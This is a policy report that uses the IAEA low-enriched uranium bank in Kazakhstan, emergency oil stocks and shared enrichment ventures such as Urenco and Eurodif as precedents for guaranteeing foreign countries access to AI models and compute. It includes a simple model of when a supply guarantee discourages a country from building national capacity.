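# Nuclear fuel banks and strategic energy reserves as precedents for guaranteed AI access

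## What a supply guarantee is meant to prevent

A supply assurance is any arrangement that promises a buyer a strategic good when normal supply fails. It may be a stockpile, a contract with a second supplier, or a pact in which importers agree to share what they hold. Reactor fuel and oil are the best-known cases. The assurance is meant both to carry the buyer through an emergency and to influence its decision, years earlier, whether to keep importing or build a costly industry of its own.

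Importing is usually cheaper than building national capacity, because a large plant with many customers has lower unit costs than a small one that serves a single country. But the import price doesn't include the loss the buyer would suffer if a supplier state (a government whose firms or territory provide the good, and which can block its export) stopped the shipments. A country that builds its own plant anyway is insuring itself against that loss. Duplication is national capacity that exists mainly because foreign supply might stop, even though importing would be cheaper. It can be sensible for the country that builds it even when other countries would pay to avoid it.

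### Why suppliers want to discourage it

Supply guarantees for uranium exist because a plant that can enrich it for reactors can also enrich it for weapons. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily in a reactor, and enrichment raises that share. Centrifuges now do this by spinning the uranium so fast that the heavier and lighter atoms separate, as Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* explains. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent. Anything below 20 percent is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and 20 percent is also the minimum for a bomb, according to a document on the website of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator.

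That risk became hard to ignore in 2003 and 2004, when it emerged that the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Nikitin, Andrews and Holt, 2011), a study for the US Congress, traces the diplomacy that followed. Governments commonly justify enrichment plants by saying they need to secure fuel for their reactors, so proposals to discourage new plants focused on other ways to secure that fuel.

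The fear behind that justification was more political than commercial. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tracks and inspects civilian nuclear material under a system called safeguards, commissioned a group of experts to study the problem. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), described a healthy market. Within two years, one Finnish power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. The group still saw a risk that a state with enrichment plants might cut off a customer to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute.

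Oil stocks cannot be turned into weapons material, and the objection to each country securing its own supply is mostly financial. An importer that expects to be served last in a shortage buys early to fill its own tanks. If many importers do this at once, they drive up the price for all of them, even when the physical shortfall is small. Each also has reason to store more than it would need if it could rely on the others. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of oil-importing countries, hold emergency stocks that they can release together, as they did in 2026. One benefit is to curb this kind of rush to buy.

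A foreign customer for artificial intelligence may depend on someone else's chips, data centres, models, or all three, and could be cut off from any of them. Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips in working data centres. Companies use it to train a model and then for inference, running the trained model to answer requests. The United States and China have 90 percent of the compute needed for the most advanced AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The model itself is a file of learned numbers, called weights, that anyone who has the file can copy. Some developers let anybody download the file, which makes the model open-weight, but the makers of many of the most capable systems keep the weights to themselves and sell only the answers.

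A supplier state that cuts off foreign buyers risks losing customers and the influence that comes with them. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance sent Europeans looking for European data centres and service providers. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), he thought the June 2026 order denying foreigners two models from the American company Anthropic would push more buyers the same way. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a similar reaction abroad, where people talked more about an American "kill switch" than about what the models could do. Buyers also have more alternatives. Dhanani (2026) points out in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that China, India and the Gulf states are all expanding what they offer.

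Uranium suppliers would mostly be content for a customer to buy from a rival, as long as it did not build centrifuges. An American AI guarantee, however, would also serve American sales, and a wary importer would notice this. Nuclear suppliers have faced similar suspicion. The IAEA experts expected some states to complain that shared arrangements left the commercial benefits of the technology to a few countries.

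### Six parts of any scheme

Arrangements for such different goods are hard to compare unless each is broken into the same parts, and six are enough here. The examples below come from the IAEA experts' 2005 discussion of a possible fuel bank, a shared reserve for reactor operators.

1. The good held, including its form. Uranium hexafluoride, the compound that goes through the centrifuges, stores well and suits most users, but it is also the easiest form to enrich further for a bomb. Finished fuel assemblies are safer in that respect and fit only the reactor they were made for.
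2. The trigger, meaning the event or finding that allows a reserve to be used or a promise to be called in. The experts had in mind the collapse of a supply contract for other than commercial reasons, which would rule out a buyer who had simply not paid. A last-resort reserve has an especially strict trigger, since the market and bilateral suppliers must both have failed first.
3. The eligibility condition: what a state must have done, or refrained from doing, before it may draw. Here it would probably have meant giving up enrichment and reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel) and accepting stricter inspections.
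4. Custody, or who physically holds the good and can therefore release or withhold it. A "virtual" bank made up of suppliers' promises would be cheap and would leave the market alone. It would also leave the uranium in exactly the countries that nervous buyers trust least.
5. Finance. A reserve earns little while it sits unused, and the experts reasoned that if a fuel bank could turn a profit the industry would already have opened one. Somebody has to agree to share a cost.
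6. The rule for sharing out, which settles who gets how much when claims exceed the stock. It hardly matters when a political dispute cuts off a single buyer. It matters a great deal in an oil shortage, which hits every importer in the same week.

### When a guarantee changes the decision

Suppose a state faces a yearly probability *p* that a foreign supplier will cut it off, and would lose *L* if that happened. Its expected loss is *pL* a year. Building national capacity would remove this risk but cost *K* a year more than importing. A state that cares only about expected cost builds if *K* is less than *pL*.

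Now add a guarantee that works with probability *q* when the cut-off comes. The expected loss shrinks to (1 − *q*)*pL*. The guarantee changes the decision only if

(1 − *q*)*pL* < *K* < *pL*.

If *K* is above *pL*, the state would not build even without the guarantee. If *K* is below (1 − *q*)*pL*, it builds despite the guarantee. Rearranging the left-hand side shows that the guarantee's reliability, *q*, must be greater than 1 − *K*/(*pL*) to prevent building.

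Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let *p* be 5 percent, *L* $20 billion and *K* $0.6 billion.

| Guarantee | Expected yearly loss if the state imports | Extra yearly cost of building | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 billion | $0.6 billion | Build |
| Works half the time (*q* = 0.5) | $0.5 billion | $0.6 billion | Import |
| Works three times in ten (*q* = 0.3) | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion | Build |

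The threshold in this example is *q* = 0.4. A promise can be quite unreliable and still prevent building, but one just below the threshold prevents none, and its sponsors still pay for the stock.

The required *q* depends on the extra cost of national capacity and on *p*. If national capacity cost only $0.1 billion extra, the guarantee would have to work more than nine times in ten. The IAEA experts expected something similar in uranium, where smaller and cheaper plants were bringing independence within reach of smaller countries. If one cut-off persuades buyers that *p* is 10 percent instead of 5, the expected loss doubles to $2 billion and the required *q* rises to 0.7, so a guarantee that works half the time is no longer enough. If the government that caused the scare is also the guarantor, buyers will also lower their estimate of *q*.

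Eligibility conditions also make a guarantee less attractive. Suppose the state values its right to build at $0.2 billion a year. Giving up that right brings the total cost of importing under the better guarantee to $0.7 billion, which makes building cheaper again. This is an obstacle for nuclear fuel guarantees because many governments regard enrichment as part of an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nikitin and colleagues thought it an open question whether any proposal then under discussion was attractive enough to persuade these governments to forgo enrichment.

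National capacity may also protect a country less than it does in the model. A country that builds a data centre still needs foreign chips to fill it. If the investment would avert only half the loss, it is worth $0.5 billion a year in the example, which is less than its cost of $0.6 billion, so the state should not build even without a guarantee.

Countries often build for reasons other than fear of a cut-off, or in addition to it, though the argument so far assumes that this fear is the reason. Leaving weapons aside, the IAEA experts listed four motives for a national enrichment plant: (1) less dependence on foreigners, (2) bad experience with suppliers, (3) prestige and hoped-for industrial spin-offs, and (4) a technical edge that might make the plant cheaper than its rivals. They thought an outside assurance of supply would address the first two. The third would require other inducements,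 and they offered no remedy for the fourth.

The model can include this as *B*, the benefit the state gets from having the plant in an ordinary year, without a threatened cut-off. The state then builds when *K* − *B* is below (1 − *q*)*pL*. With *B* at $0.3 billion, the guarantee in the example must work more than 70 percent of the time, instead of 40, to keep the state from building. Once *B* exceeds *K*, the state builds even if the guarantee is perfect, because it would build even if there were no risk of a cut-off.

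Industrial policy can have aims that a supply guarantee would not serve. Global Government Forum's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty* (2026) reported that Britain launched a £500 million Sovereign AI fund in April 2026. Ministers wanted it to help British AI companies start up and compete abroad, and to give the country more capability of its own. A reliable supply of American models would not help British companies do either of those things.

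A country may also want its own enrichment plant because of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *No Rush to Enrich* criticises an American plan for a small enrichment plant that could cost $10 billion or more, when the European company Urenco could make one of its intended products far more cheaply. But the government's case for national enrichment begins with tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons, and a guarantee of civilian fuel would not meet that need. The IAEA experts conceded that a state without nuclear weapons but determined to get them might turn down even a very lucrative alternative. A guarantee may still be worth offering to such a state, because a government that refuses cheap and dependable fuel has a harder time explaining what its centrifuges are for.

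### How much national building there is in AI

The best available measure is a count of government-backed projects in what governments call sovereign AI, meaning national capability in chips, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. The index's own page lists 185. The index excludes the United States and China.

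The number of projects has grown slightly less than the index suggests. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, from the newsletter consensusdrift, reports that the first edition of the index, published in April 2026, listed 139 projects. The total has since risen by 45, but governments launched only 41 new projects in the whole first half of the year, so some of the increase must be older projects that the compilers added later. The number of projects is also a poor guide to investment, because ten countries account for roughly 90 percent of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds. Those sums include both announced plans and money already spent.

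Projects listed in CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) do not necessarily duplicate what foreign companies sell, because the index's entry rules are broad. A project needs material government support and a stated national interest, which can be security, economic opportunity or the preservation of a language. The minimum public contribution is $2 million for a computing project and $250,000 for a model or a dataset. A collection of texts in a language that foreign companies neglect can therefore qualify, even though nobody abroad was selling one. Brookings (2026) criticizes the phrase "AI sovereignty" as similarly broad because it combines strategic, economic and cultural aims.

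Models trained from scratch are the most likely candidates. CNAS counts 21 of them, between a third and two-fifths of all model projects depending on which of its totals is used. It says more countries are training their own because they worry about losing access to foreign providers. All of these models lag far behind the frontier, but they can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one of them, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

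Most of the other projects rely on foreign suppliers. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, usually an American one, and 45 percent of the computing projects use chips from the American company Nvidia. CNAS concludes that a national data centre shifts a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. This is the case of incomplete protection in the model above, and it suggests that many governments either expect a very large loss from a cut-off or are building for other reasons.

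Even a single project can be hard to classify. In South Korea, a consortium led by SK Telecom trained a large language model, A.X K1, from scratch on Nvidia chips. Its stated purpose is to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models. It is also meant to handle Korean language and culture better than those models do, and to help make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. A dependable foreign supply would weaken only the first of these reasons, and the index does not record which one was decisive.

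## The IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in a warehouse in eastern Kazakhstan. This stock, the IAEA LEU Bank, is strictly a last-resort reserve. The IAEA will sell uranium from it to a member state whose power reactor cannot get fuel any other way. The bank belongs to an international organisation rather than a supplier state.

### From an offer to a full warehouse

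In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to help create a nuclear fuel reserve. Holgate, then an NTI vice-president, explained the conditions at the IAEA's General Conference. Within two years, the agency had to approve the reserve and member states had to add $100 million or uranium of the same value. NTI intended the reserve for countries that had chosen to import their fuel rather than build enrichment plants.

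Kuwait's pledge in March 2009 completed the $100 million. Approval took longer, and NTI extended its deadline three times, according to Horner, in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors* lists these pledges:

| Donor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | $50 million |
| United States | $49.54 million |
| European Commission | up to €24.4 million |
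| Kuwait | $10 million |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million |
| Norway | $5 million |
| Kazakhstan | $400,000 |
| World Nuclear Transport Institute | €10,000 |

The bank's funding totals roughly $150 million, none of it from the IAEA's regular budget. The American Nuclear Society's *NNSA reallocates $10 million toward peaceful uses of nuclear technology* reports that the IAEA told Washington in about 2020 that it did not expect to use the whole American gift, and that the United States moved $10 million to other IAEA work, including a cancer programme. The donors' original pledges were meant to cover running costs until 2036.

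On 3 December 2010 the Board of Governors, the 35 governments that supervise the IAEA, authorised the bank. Twenty-eight voted for it and none against, six abstained, and Pakistan was absent. A year earlier, eight members had voted against a similar reserve in Russia. Horner attributes the difference to American lobbying and a change in the Board's membership. The plan's wording probably helped too. Many developing countries suspected fuel banks were a first step towards restricting enrichment, so the plan included a promise that access "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel cycle.

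That promise changed the bargain NTI had outlined. Harvey points out in *From Theory to Reality* that a country can draw on the bank even if it already enriches uranium or plans to start. Buyers give up nothing to be eligible, so the sponsors get no commitment in return for their money.

The bank also needed a host. Holgate argued that the uranium had to be outside the six main supplier countries for buyers to see it as a real back-up, and ideally at a plant already licensed to handle it. Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country, and its Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen had decades of experience with nuclear material. Reports in February 2013 suggested the bank would go elsewhere because of earthquake risk and local opposition, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan signs IAEA 'fuel bank' agreement*, but the talks later returned to Ulba.

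Those talks took nearly three and a half years. Rauf (2015), who had coordinated the project at the IAEA until 2012, attributed this to both sides' inexperience and the agency's demands. The parties signed the host agreement on 27 August 2015. Kazakhstan has no coast, so the IAEA also needed permission to move uranium through a neighbour, and it had signed a transit agreement with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, in June 2015.

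In 2018 the agency signed purchase contracts with Orano of France and Kazatomprom of Kazakhstan. Orano's 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019 and Kazatomprom's 28 on 10 December. The last delivery came thirteen years after NTI's offer and five years after the bank was originally supposed to open.

### Who owns the uranium and who guards it

The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016) reproduces the full host agreement, which separates ownership of the uranium from physical control. The IAEA owns the uranium. Kazakhstan may not search, seize or expropriate it, and export bans do not apply to it. The IAEA pays one euro a year for storage and may put its own locks and seals on its property. Kazakhstan provides the guards, building, electricity and licensed operator, and is responsible for safety.

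The IAEA's custody of the fuel depends on Kazakhstan keeping its word. If Kazakhstan refused to release the fuel, the IAEA could take the dispute to three arbitrators, but each side has six months to name its arbitrator, and a reactor might need fuel sooner than that. The arrangement is credible mostly because Kazakhstan has little to gain from refusing. It exports natural uranium, and a refusal would damage its reputation as a supplier.

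The agreement came into force on 31 January 2017 for ten years. It renews for another ten unless one party gives notice at least a year before the term ends. That deadline passed in January 2026, so unless either party gave notice, the bank can stay in Kazakhstan until 2037.

### How a state would draw on it

If a foreign supplier stopped delivering fuel to a country with one power reactor, the country's government would first have to show that the supply of LEU is "disrupted due to exceptional circumstances impacting availability and/or transfer", in the IAEA's wording.

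The trigger in an earlier draft required that the disruption have neither a technical nor a commercial cause. In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, doubted that the agency's Director General could apply this test, because the IAEA does not know the commercial terms of fuel contracts. Arbitrators who do see those terms can take months or years to decide which party broke a contract. The published wording omits the commercial test, which seems to let the Director General ask whether the country can get uranium without first deciding who is at fault if it can't. It also leaves much to the Director General's interpretation of "exceptional".

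The country must also have failed to obtain LEU on the commercial market, from another government or "by any other such means". Goldschmidt questioned whether the Director General could confirm this either. A government could produce letters of refusal, but the published criteria do not specify how many sellers it must have approached, or whether an offer at five times the usual price means the market is still working.

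The country must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its peaceful nuclear activities to IAEA inspection. In its latest annual report, the agency must have found no diversion of declared nuclear material, and the Board must not be considering any safeguards issue concerning the country. India, Israel and Pakistan do not meet the requirement for a comprehensive agreement because theirs cover only particular facilities. India voted for the bank anyway and said it would like to take part as a supplier.

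Goldschmidt thought the draft conditions were too weak. A finding about *declared* material doesn't rule out hidden material, so he wanted the IAEA to confirm at least that it had no sign of undeclared material or activities. He would have preferred to require the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The Board did not go that far. Harvey defends the lighter rule, arguing that the bank exists to make imports dependable and that every extra condition reduces the number of countries that might rely on it.

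The condition about the Board's agenda reintroduces some politics. Harvey sees the Board as protecting the applicant, because a majority could dismiss a false accusation. But a majority could also keep an inquiry open, which would deny the country the uranium. The Board that approved the bank included the United States, Russia, China and France, all of which sell enrichment. A buyer that fears these governments would have reason to trust the guarantee a little less.

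The Director General then decides whether the request meets the criteria. The Board receives reports but does not vote on the case, so a supplier state cannot block a sale by rallying votes against it. Holgate suggested in 2006 that some countries might want drawing rights approved in advance before they would depend on a reserve, but the published procedure begins only when a country makes a request. A government deciding today whether to build centrifuges can check its eligibility against the current criteria, but it has to guess whether it will still qualify in fifteen years.

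An approved country signs a supply agreement. Under the model terms Rauf lists, the country may use the uranium only in the power plant that lost its supply, and may not enrich it further or pass it on without the IAEA's consent. The country must also accept safeguards on the uranium and on any plutonium that forms as the fuel burns. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any national export controls.

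He also describes a dispute over "flags", the trade's term for the rights of the country that produced nuclear material to approve its later transfer. Some supplier states wanted to keep these rights over uranium they sold to the bank. The IAEA's staff insisted on buying only uranium free of such conditions, because a reserve that needs suppliers' permission is of little use to a country that suppliers have cut off. The model agreement is still somewhat ambiguous, because it refers to the IAEA's obligations to the states where the uranium originated or was processed. Under the interpretation in an internal IAEA note from 2012, any eligible state could still receive the uranium, but a supplier might read the agreement differently in a crisis.

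The buyer must pay before the uranium is shipped, and the price is the full cost of restocking the bank. Holgate had suggested charging the price in the contract that the supplier had failed to honour, so that nobody could gain by staging a dispute to get cheaper uranium. The adopted rule protects the donors from losses, but the bank insures the buyer only against having no uranium at all. If a disruption had driven up prices, the buyer would have to pay the higher price.

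The IAEA then has to refill the bank. Its original order, placed in a calm market, took more than a year from contract to final delivery. A country that emptied the bank could therefore leave others without a reserve for a year or more, just when they might want one. Kazatomprom's 28 cylinders, nearly half the stock, held Kazakh uranium that a Russian plant had enriched. If Russia cut off supply, the IAEA would need another enricher for that share.

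### How far 90 tonnes goes

Ninety tonnes is enough for about one full core of a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, the most common type. A new reactor needs a full core to start, but a running reactor replaces only part of its fuel at each refuelling, so the same stock would provide about three reloads. That would keep one reactor supplying a large city with electricity for about three years.

When Rauf wrote, the world market provided more than 380 reloads a year, or a little over one a day. The bank therefore holds about three days' worth of world supply, less than 1 percent of a year's. The comparison is still roughly right because the number of operating reactors barely changed between 2015 and 2021. Rauf counted 438 in 2015, and Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* gives around 440 for 2021. Another 51 were under construction.

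The bank could supply three reactors of this size at once with one reload each, but a first core for one new reactor would use up the whole stock. The published criteria lack one of the six parts that any scheme needs, a rule for sharing out the stock, so it is unclear whether the first applicant would get everything or the IAEA would hold some back. The lack of a rule would matter most if a large supplier stopped selling to everyone.

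The sponsors kept the reserve small partly to avoid disturbing the market and partly because of the countries they meant it to serve. An American official told Horner that the bank was for countries whose nuclear programmes were "just starting out" and that India's was far too big for it. Three years of fuel is a serious guarantee for a country with one reactor because it gives the country time to find another supplier. The same reserve would refuel only a few reactors, and only once, in a country with twenty.

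### From cylinders to fuel

Reactors cannot use the bank's uranium in its stored form. It is stored as uranium hexafluoride, a waxy solid at storage temperature, in 60 steel cylinders that each contain about a tonne and a half of LEU. A factory has to convert it to uranium oxide and press it into pellets. The pellets go into rods, and the rods into assemblies whose design depends on the reactor.

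The recipient must arrange for the LEU to be made into fuel. The host agreement and the supply criteria cover its release from the store, and the IAEA does not guarantee fabrication. Holgate noted in 2006 that fuel contracts often include fabrication, sometimes in a different country from the enrichment. If a cut-off stops only the enriched uranium, the usual factory can use the IAEA's uranium instead, but if the same government also blocks the fuel assemblies, the country needs another manufacturer with a licensed design for its reactor. The bank includes neither Holgate's proposal to license alternative manufacturers in advance nor Japan's suggestion of standby agreements for each stage of fuel production.

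The bank has this weakness because it holds uranium in a form that suits most reactors. Its reliability, *q* in the earlier model, therefore cannot be higher than the chance of finding a factory willing and able to make the fuel. A buyer that gets both uranium and assemblies from the same supplier would have to judge that chance separately, and could reasonably find it low.

### The way out of Kazakhstan

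The cylinders leave Ulba by train. The tested route runs several thousand kilometres through Russia to St Petersburg. Orano's delivery from France travelled in the opposite direction, by sea and rail through Russia, and took more than four weeks. Kazakhstan is entitled to 90 days' notice before IAEA property crosses its border. The notice period and the journey together suggest about four months between a decision and the arrival of the cylinders, and a factory must then make the uranium into fuel. A country therefore has to request the uranium well before its reactor is nearly out of fuel.

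Russia promised in 2015 that the bank's uranium could cross its territory without interference, restrictions or taxes. Three years later the IAEA hired the Russian company Tenex to handle the transport, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank* describes. The route has been harder to count on since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A country that loses Russian fuel in a political dispute is one of the more plausible applicants to the bank, and its replacement uranium would travel through Russia under Rosatom's supervision. Nobody knows whether Russia would keep its promise in such a case, because no uranium has ever left the bank.

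It is also legally unclear who would own the uranium in transit. Rauf writes that the recipient must take ownership and liability at Ulba, but he describes the Russian transit agreement as covering uranium that the IAEA owns. Kazakhstan's exemption from export restrictions also applies to IAEA property. If ownership passed at Ulba, the uranium might lose both protections before it reached the border. The supply agreement could avoid this by having the IAEA keep ownership for longer, but the agency would then bear more of the liability that the early handover was meant to spare it.

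The alternative route runs east through China, for which the IAEA has a transit agreement and a transport contract. Rauf mentions a railway route to the port of Shanghai. The bank has never used it, since both deliveries in 2019 came through Russia. China, like Russia, sells enrichment, so both agreed routes out pass through a main supplier state, even though the uranium is stored outside those states, as Holgate wanted. A route west across the Caspian Sea would avoid Russia and China, but Jawerth lists transit agreements only with those two countries.

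Kazakhstan has kept the trust of rival governments. In May 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said Kazakhstan was willing to take Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched close to weapons grade if Washington and Tehran reached a deal, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026). The fuel bank's present agreement limits enrichment to 4.95 percent, so the bank could not hold that material.

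### Why nobody has used it

No state appears ever to have asked for the uranium. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that the Ulba plant told a Kazakh news agency there had been no requests since the bank was completed in December 2019. Requests go to the IAEA, so the plant might not hear of one that the Director General turned down, but it would know if any cylinders had left. All 60 were still there in January 2026, according to Вологодская (2026), *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений*.

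The IAEA has kept the bank's cylinders ready for transport. In 2023 and 2024, inspectors checked them with ultrasound, so they did not have to empty and refill them to test for leaks. An IAEA team reviewed the site's safety and security in September 2025 and was satisfied with how the bank was working, according to the Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025).

Supporters can argue that an untouched stock is a success. A supplier gains less from cutting off a customer that can turn to the IAEA, so it may not try, and the customer has less reason to build centrifuges. The agency described the bank as "designed to be used rarely". The argument is most convincing for a country with one or two reactors, where the stock would last longer than many political disputes. Ninety tonnes seems unlikely to restrain a supplier in a dispute with a country that has a large reactor fleet.

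The simpler explanation is that buyers have not needed the bank. Harvey judged that the fuel market generally worked efficiently and reliably before the bank existed. The bank's rules also prevent it from selling fuel while any other supplier will, so a utility that loses one supplier buys from another instead of asking the IAEA. For thirteen years after NTI's offer, the world's reactors refuelled without the bank. Holgate's case for the reserve and Harvey's review include no example of a power reactor that had shut down for lack of LEU. If there were no emergencies for the bank to relieve before 2019, their absence since then is weak evidence that it prevents them.

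If so, most countries would have kept importing without any guarantee, because *pL* in the earlier model was already below *K*. The bank could have changed the decision only for a country close to the threshold. The best evidence that it did would be a government's statement that it dropped or postponed an enrichment plan partly because of the bank. Harvey, writing before the bank had a site or any uranium, thought it was too early to know how it would affect the spread of enrichment. He expected it to reassure countries that only wanted electricity, but to make no difference to those that wanted prestige or the option of a weapon.

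The market explanation fits the record better, though seven years is a short time to judge insurance against a rare event. The bank also covers only a narrow case. A country must be able to pay in advance and have no open questions from inspectors, and every seller must have refused it, though most would be glad to have such a customer.

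## Earlier and rival plans to share uranium enrichment

The idea of an international fuel bank is older than the IAEA. In December 1953 President Eisenhower asked governments to give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it for electricity, farming and medicine. Eisenhower used the word "bank" in the speech, which Rauf quotes.

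The agency was founded as the IAEA, but governments never gave it the pool of material. They mostly traded reactors and fuel directly with one another. According to the IAEA experts' 2005 report, the IAEA was briefly the legal owner of American fuel bound for foreign research reactors in a few cases in the 1960s, but never handled the fuel.

### Why the 1980s negotiations failed

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and the oil crisis of that decade led governments to expect a rush to build reactors. Several international studies then examined ways to limit the number of national enrichment and reprocessing plants. One of them, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation of 1977 to 1980, identified two possible back-ups for a buyer whose fuel supply was interrupted: a network of suppliers ready to stand in for one another, and a fuel bank.

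In 1980 the IAEA set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply, open to all states, to negotiate an agreement. According to United Nations records, Romania welcomed the committee at the General Assembly in 1981 but insisted that preventing the spread of weapons must not become a way to limit access to nuclear energy.

The committee stopped work in 1987 without agreeing on either general principles for nuclear trade or an emergency mechanism. The IAEA experts attributed the failure of this and similar efforts mainly to disagreement over what a state had to promise before it could take part. Suppliers usually kept a right to approve what a buyer later did with nuclear material. Buyers wanted rules that were at least uniform and predictable, because a supplier could use its power to withhold consent as leverage. The experts saw that suppliers would not readily give up these rights.

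Many members without nuclear power also refused to agree on one part of the package before the rest. They had no reactors to refuel, so an emergency mechanism would have given them little, and they would have lost bargaining power over the general principles by accepting it.

The problem also became less urgent as countries built fewer reactors than expected. According to the IAEA record, one delegate complained at the 1987 General Conference that the committee had not succeeded after more than five years. The delegate added that the more developing countries fulfilled treaties such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the less they benefited from nuclear technology.

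### Who would make the promise

Rauf counts about twelve new proposals in the four years after 2003. The simplest were promises of supply, and the IAEA experts' report discusses three possible guarantors:

- Enrichment companies could promise to serve a country that another company had cut off. Somebody would have to pay for the spare capacity, and the promise would be worth little if the company's own government blocked the export.
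- A group of governments could make the promise and require or pay their companies to honour it. Buyers would still depend on the countries they feared.
- The IAEA could make the promise, with supplier governments behind it. The experts thought buyers would find this more reassuring, but a country relying on it would have to deal with the 35 governments on the IAEA's Board instead of one or a few.

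In 2006 six countries with large enrichment industries (the United States, Russia, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain) proposed combining supplier guarantees with a fuel reserve. A customer that lost its supplier for political reasons unrelated to proliferation could turn to the IAEA, which would check the customer's record and ask the other suppliers to step in, with the reserve as backup. The offer was for countries that bought their fuel abroad and did not pursue enrichment or reprocessing themselves. The plan was cheap because most of the fuel would come from existing plants. It would have worked best for a customer in a dispute with one of the six, and badly for one that most of them distrusted.

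Germany also proposed a new enrichment plant on land that a host country would place under IAEA administration. A group of states would pay for the plant and a company would run it commercially, while the IAEA would control deliveries. This would have given the agency influence over continuing production, whereas the bank in Kazakhstan holds only a fixed stock. Nobody built the plant, and the world already had enough enrichment capacity. The IAEA experts put capacity at about 50 million separative work units (the industry's measure of enrichment) a year and demand in 2004 at about 38 million.

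### Owning part of a plant

A share in an enrichment plant can be a country's normal source of supply, whereas a reserve helps only after that supply has failed. The country pays for part of the plant in advance and gets part of the output every year, without having to prove an emergency. But its money is tied up in a plant that may turn out to be too large or out of date.

Europe has tried sharing enrichment in two ways. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco in the early 1970s, mainly for commercial reasons. Each could have developed centrifuges for its own reactors, but at an uncompetitive cost. Politics also played a part, because an enrichment plant in Germany was sensitive at the time. The first German-owned capacity was therefore at a joint plant in the Netherlands with an international team.

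A committee of the three governments decides where Urenco's major plants go, which customers are acceptable and who may receive its technology, while the company's managers run the business. All three countries have access to centrifuge technology, but after a 1993 reorganisation they divided the work, with plant design in Britain, manufacturing in the Netherlands and research in Germany. A country that left could keep running its existing plant, but making centrifuges for a new one would be difficult and expensive. This gives each partner a practical reason to stay, in addition to the treaty.

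Eurodif, founded in 1973, had a single plant in France. The plant used gaseous diffusion, an older method that pushes uranium gas through porous barriers, and only France held the barrier technology. Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran contributed money and expected enriched uranium in return. The IAEA experts considered this the better model for preventing proliferation because the partners learned nothing they could use in a plant of their own. For the same reason, it would appeal mainly to countries that wanted only fuel. When diffusion became uncompetitive, the foreign partners had to rely on France's confidential assessment of what should replace it. France chose Urenco's centrifuges, under an agreement among four governments to protect the technology.

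These precautions matter because enriching uranium to 3.5 percent uranium-235, a normal level for reactor fuel, takes six-tenths of the enrichment work needed for weapons material. The experts estimated that the centrifuges needed to make enough material for one bomb would fit in a good-sized office conference room.

A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco and later passed them on, according to an analysis by The Washington Institute, a think tank. The institute found no comparable leak from Eurodif.

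Eurodif's weakness was financial. Italy took a 23 percent share, then built fewer reactors than it had planned, and still had to accept and pay for uranium it could not use. A buyer with a right to draw on a reserve does not have to pay for uranium it leaves there. Urenco had investment problems too. Its partners first shared the cost of each plant equally, then moved towards national ownership as they disagreed about when to build, and later returned to a single company.

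### What Iran's share in Eurodif secured

Iran held its share of Eurodif indirectly, through a French-Iranian company called Sofidif. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes a report that Sofidif owned 25 percent of Eurodif and Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif, which made Iran's share of Eurodif 10 percent.

Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* describes how the arrangement ended. In 1974 the shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy 10 percent of the plant's output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, Iran cancelled the agreement and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power.

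Iran then wanted its loan back, and the French side wanted compensation for the cancelled orders. Eurodif and Sofidif asked the French courts to freeze the repayments, as vLex's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* describes. In 1982 the Paris Court of Appeal rejected the freeze, reasoning that the money would become public funds of the Iranian state, but the Court of Cassation allowed the companies' appeal.

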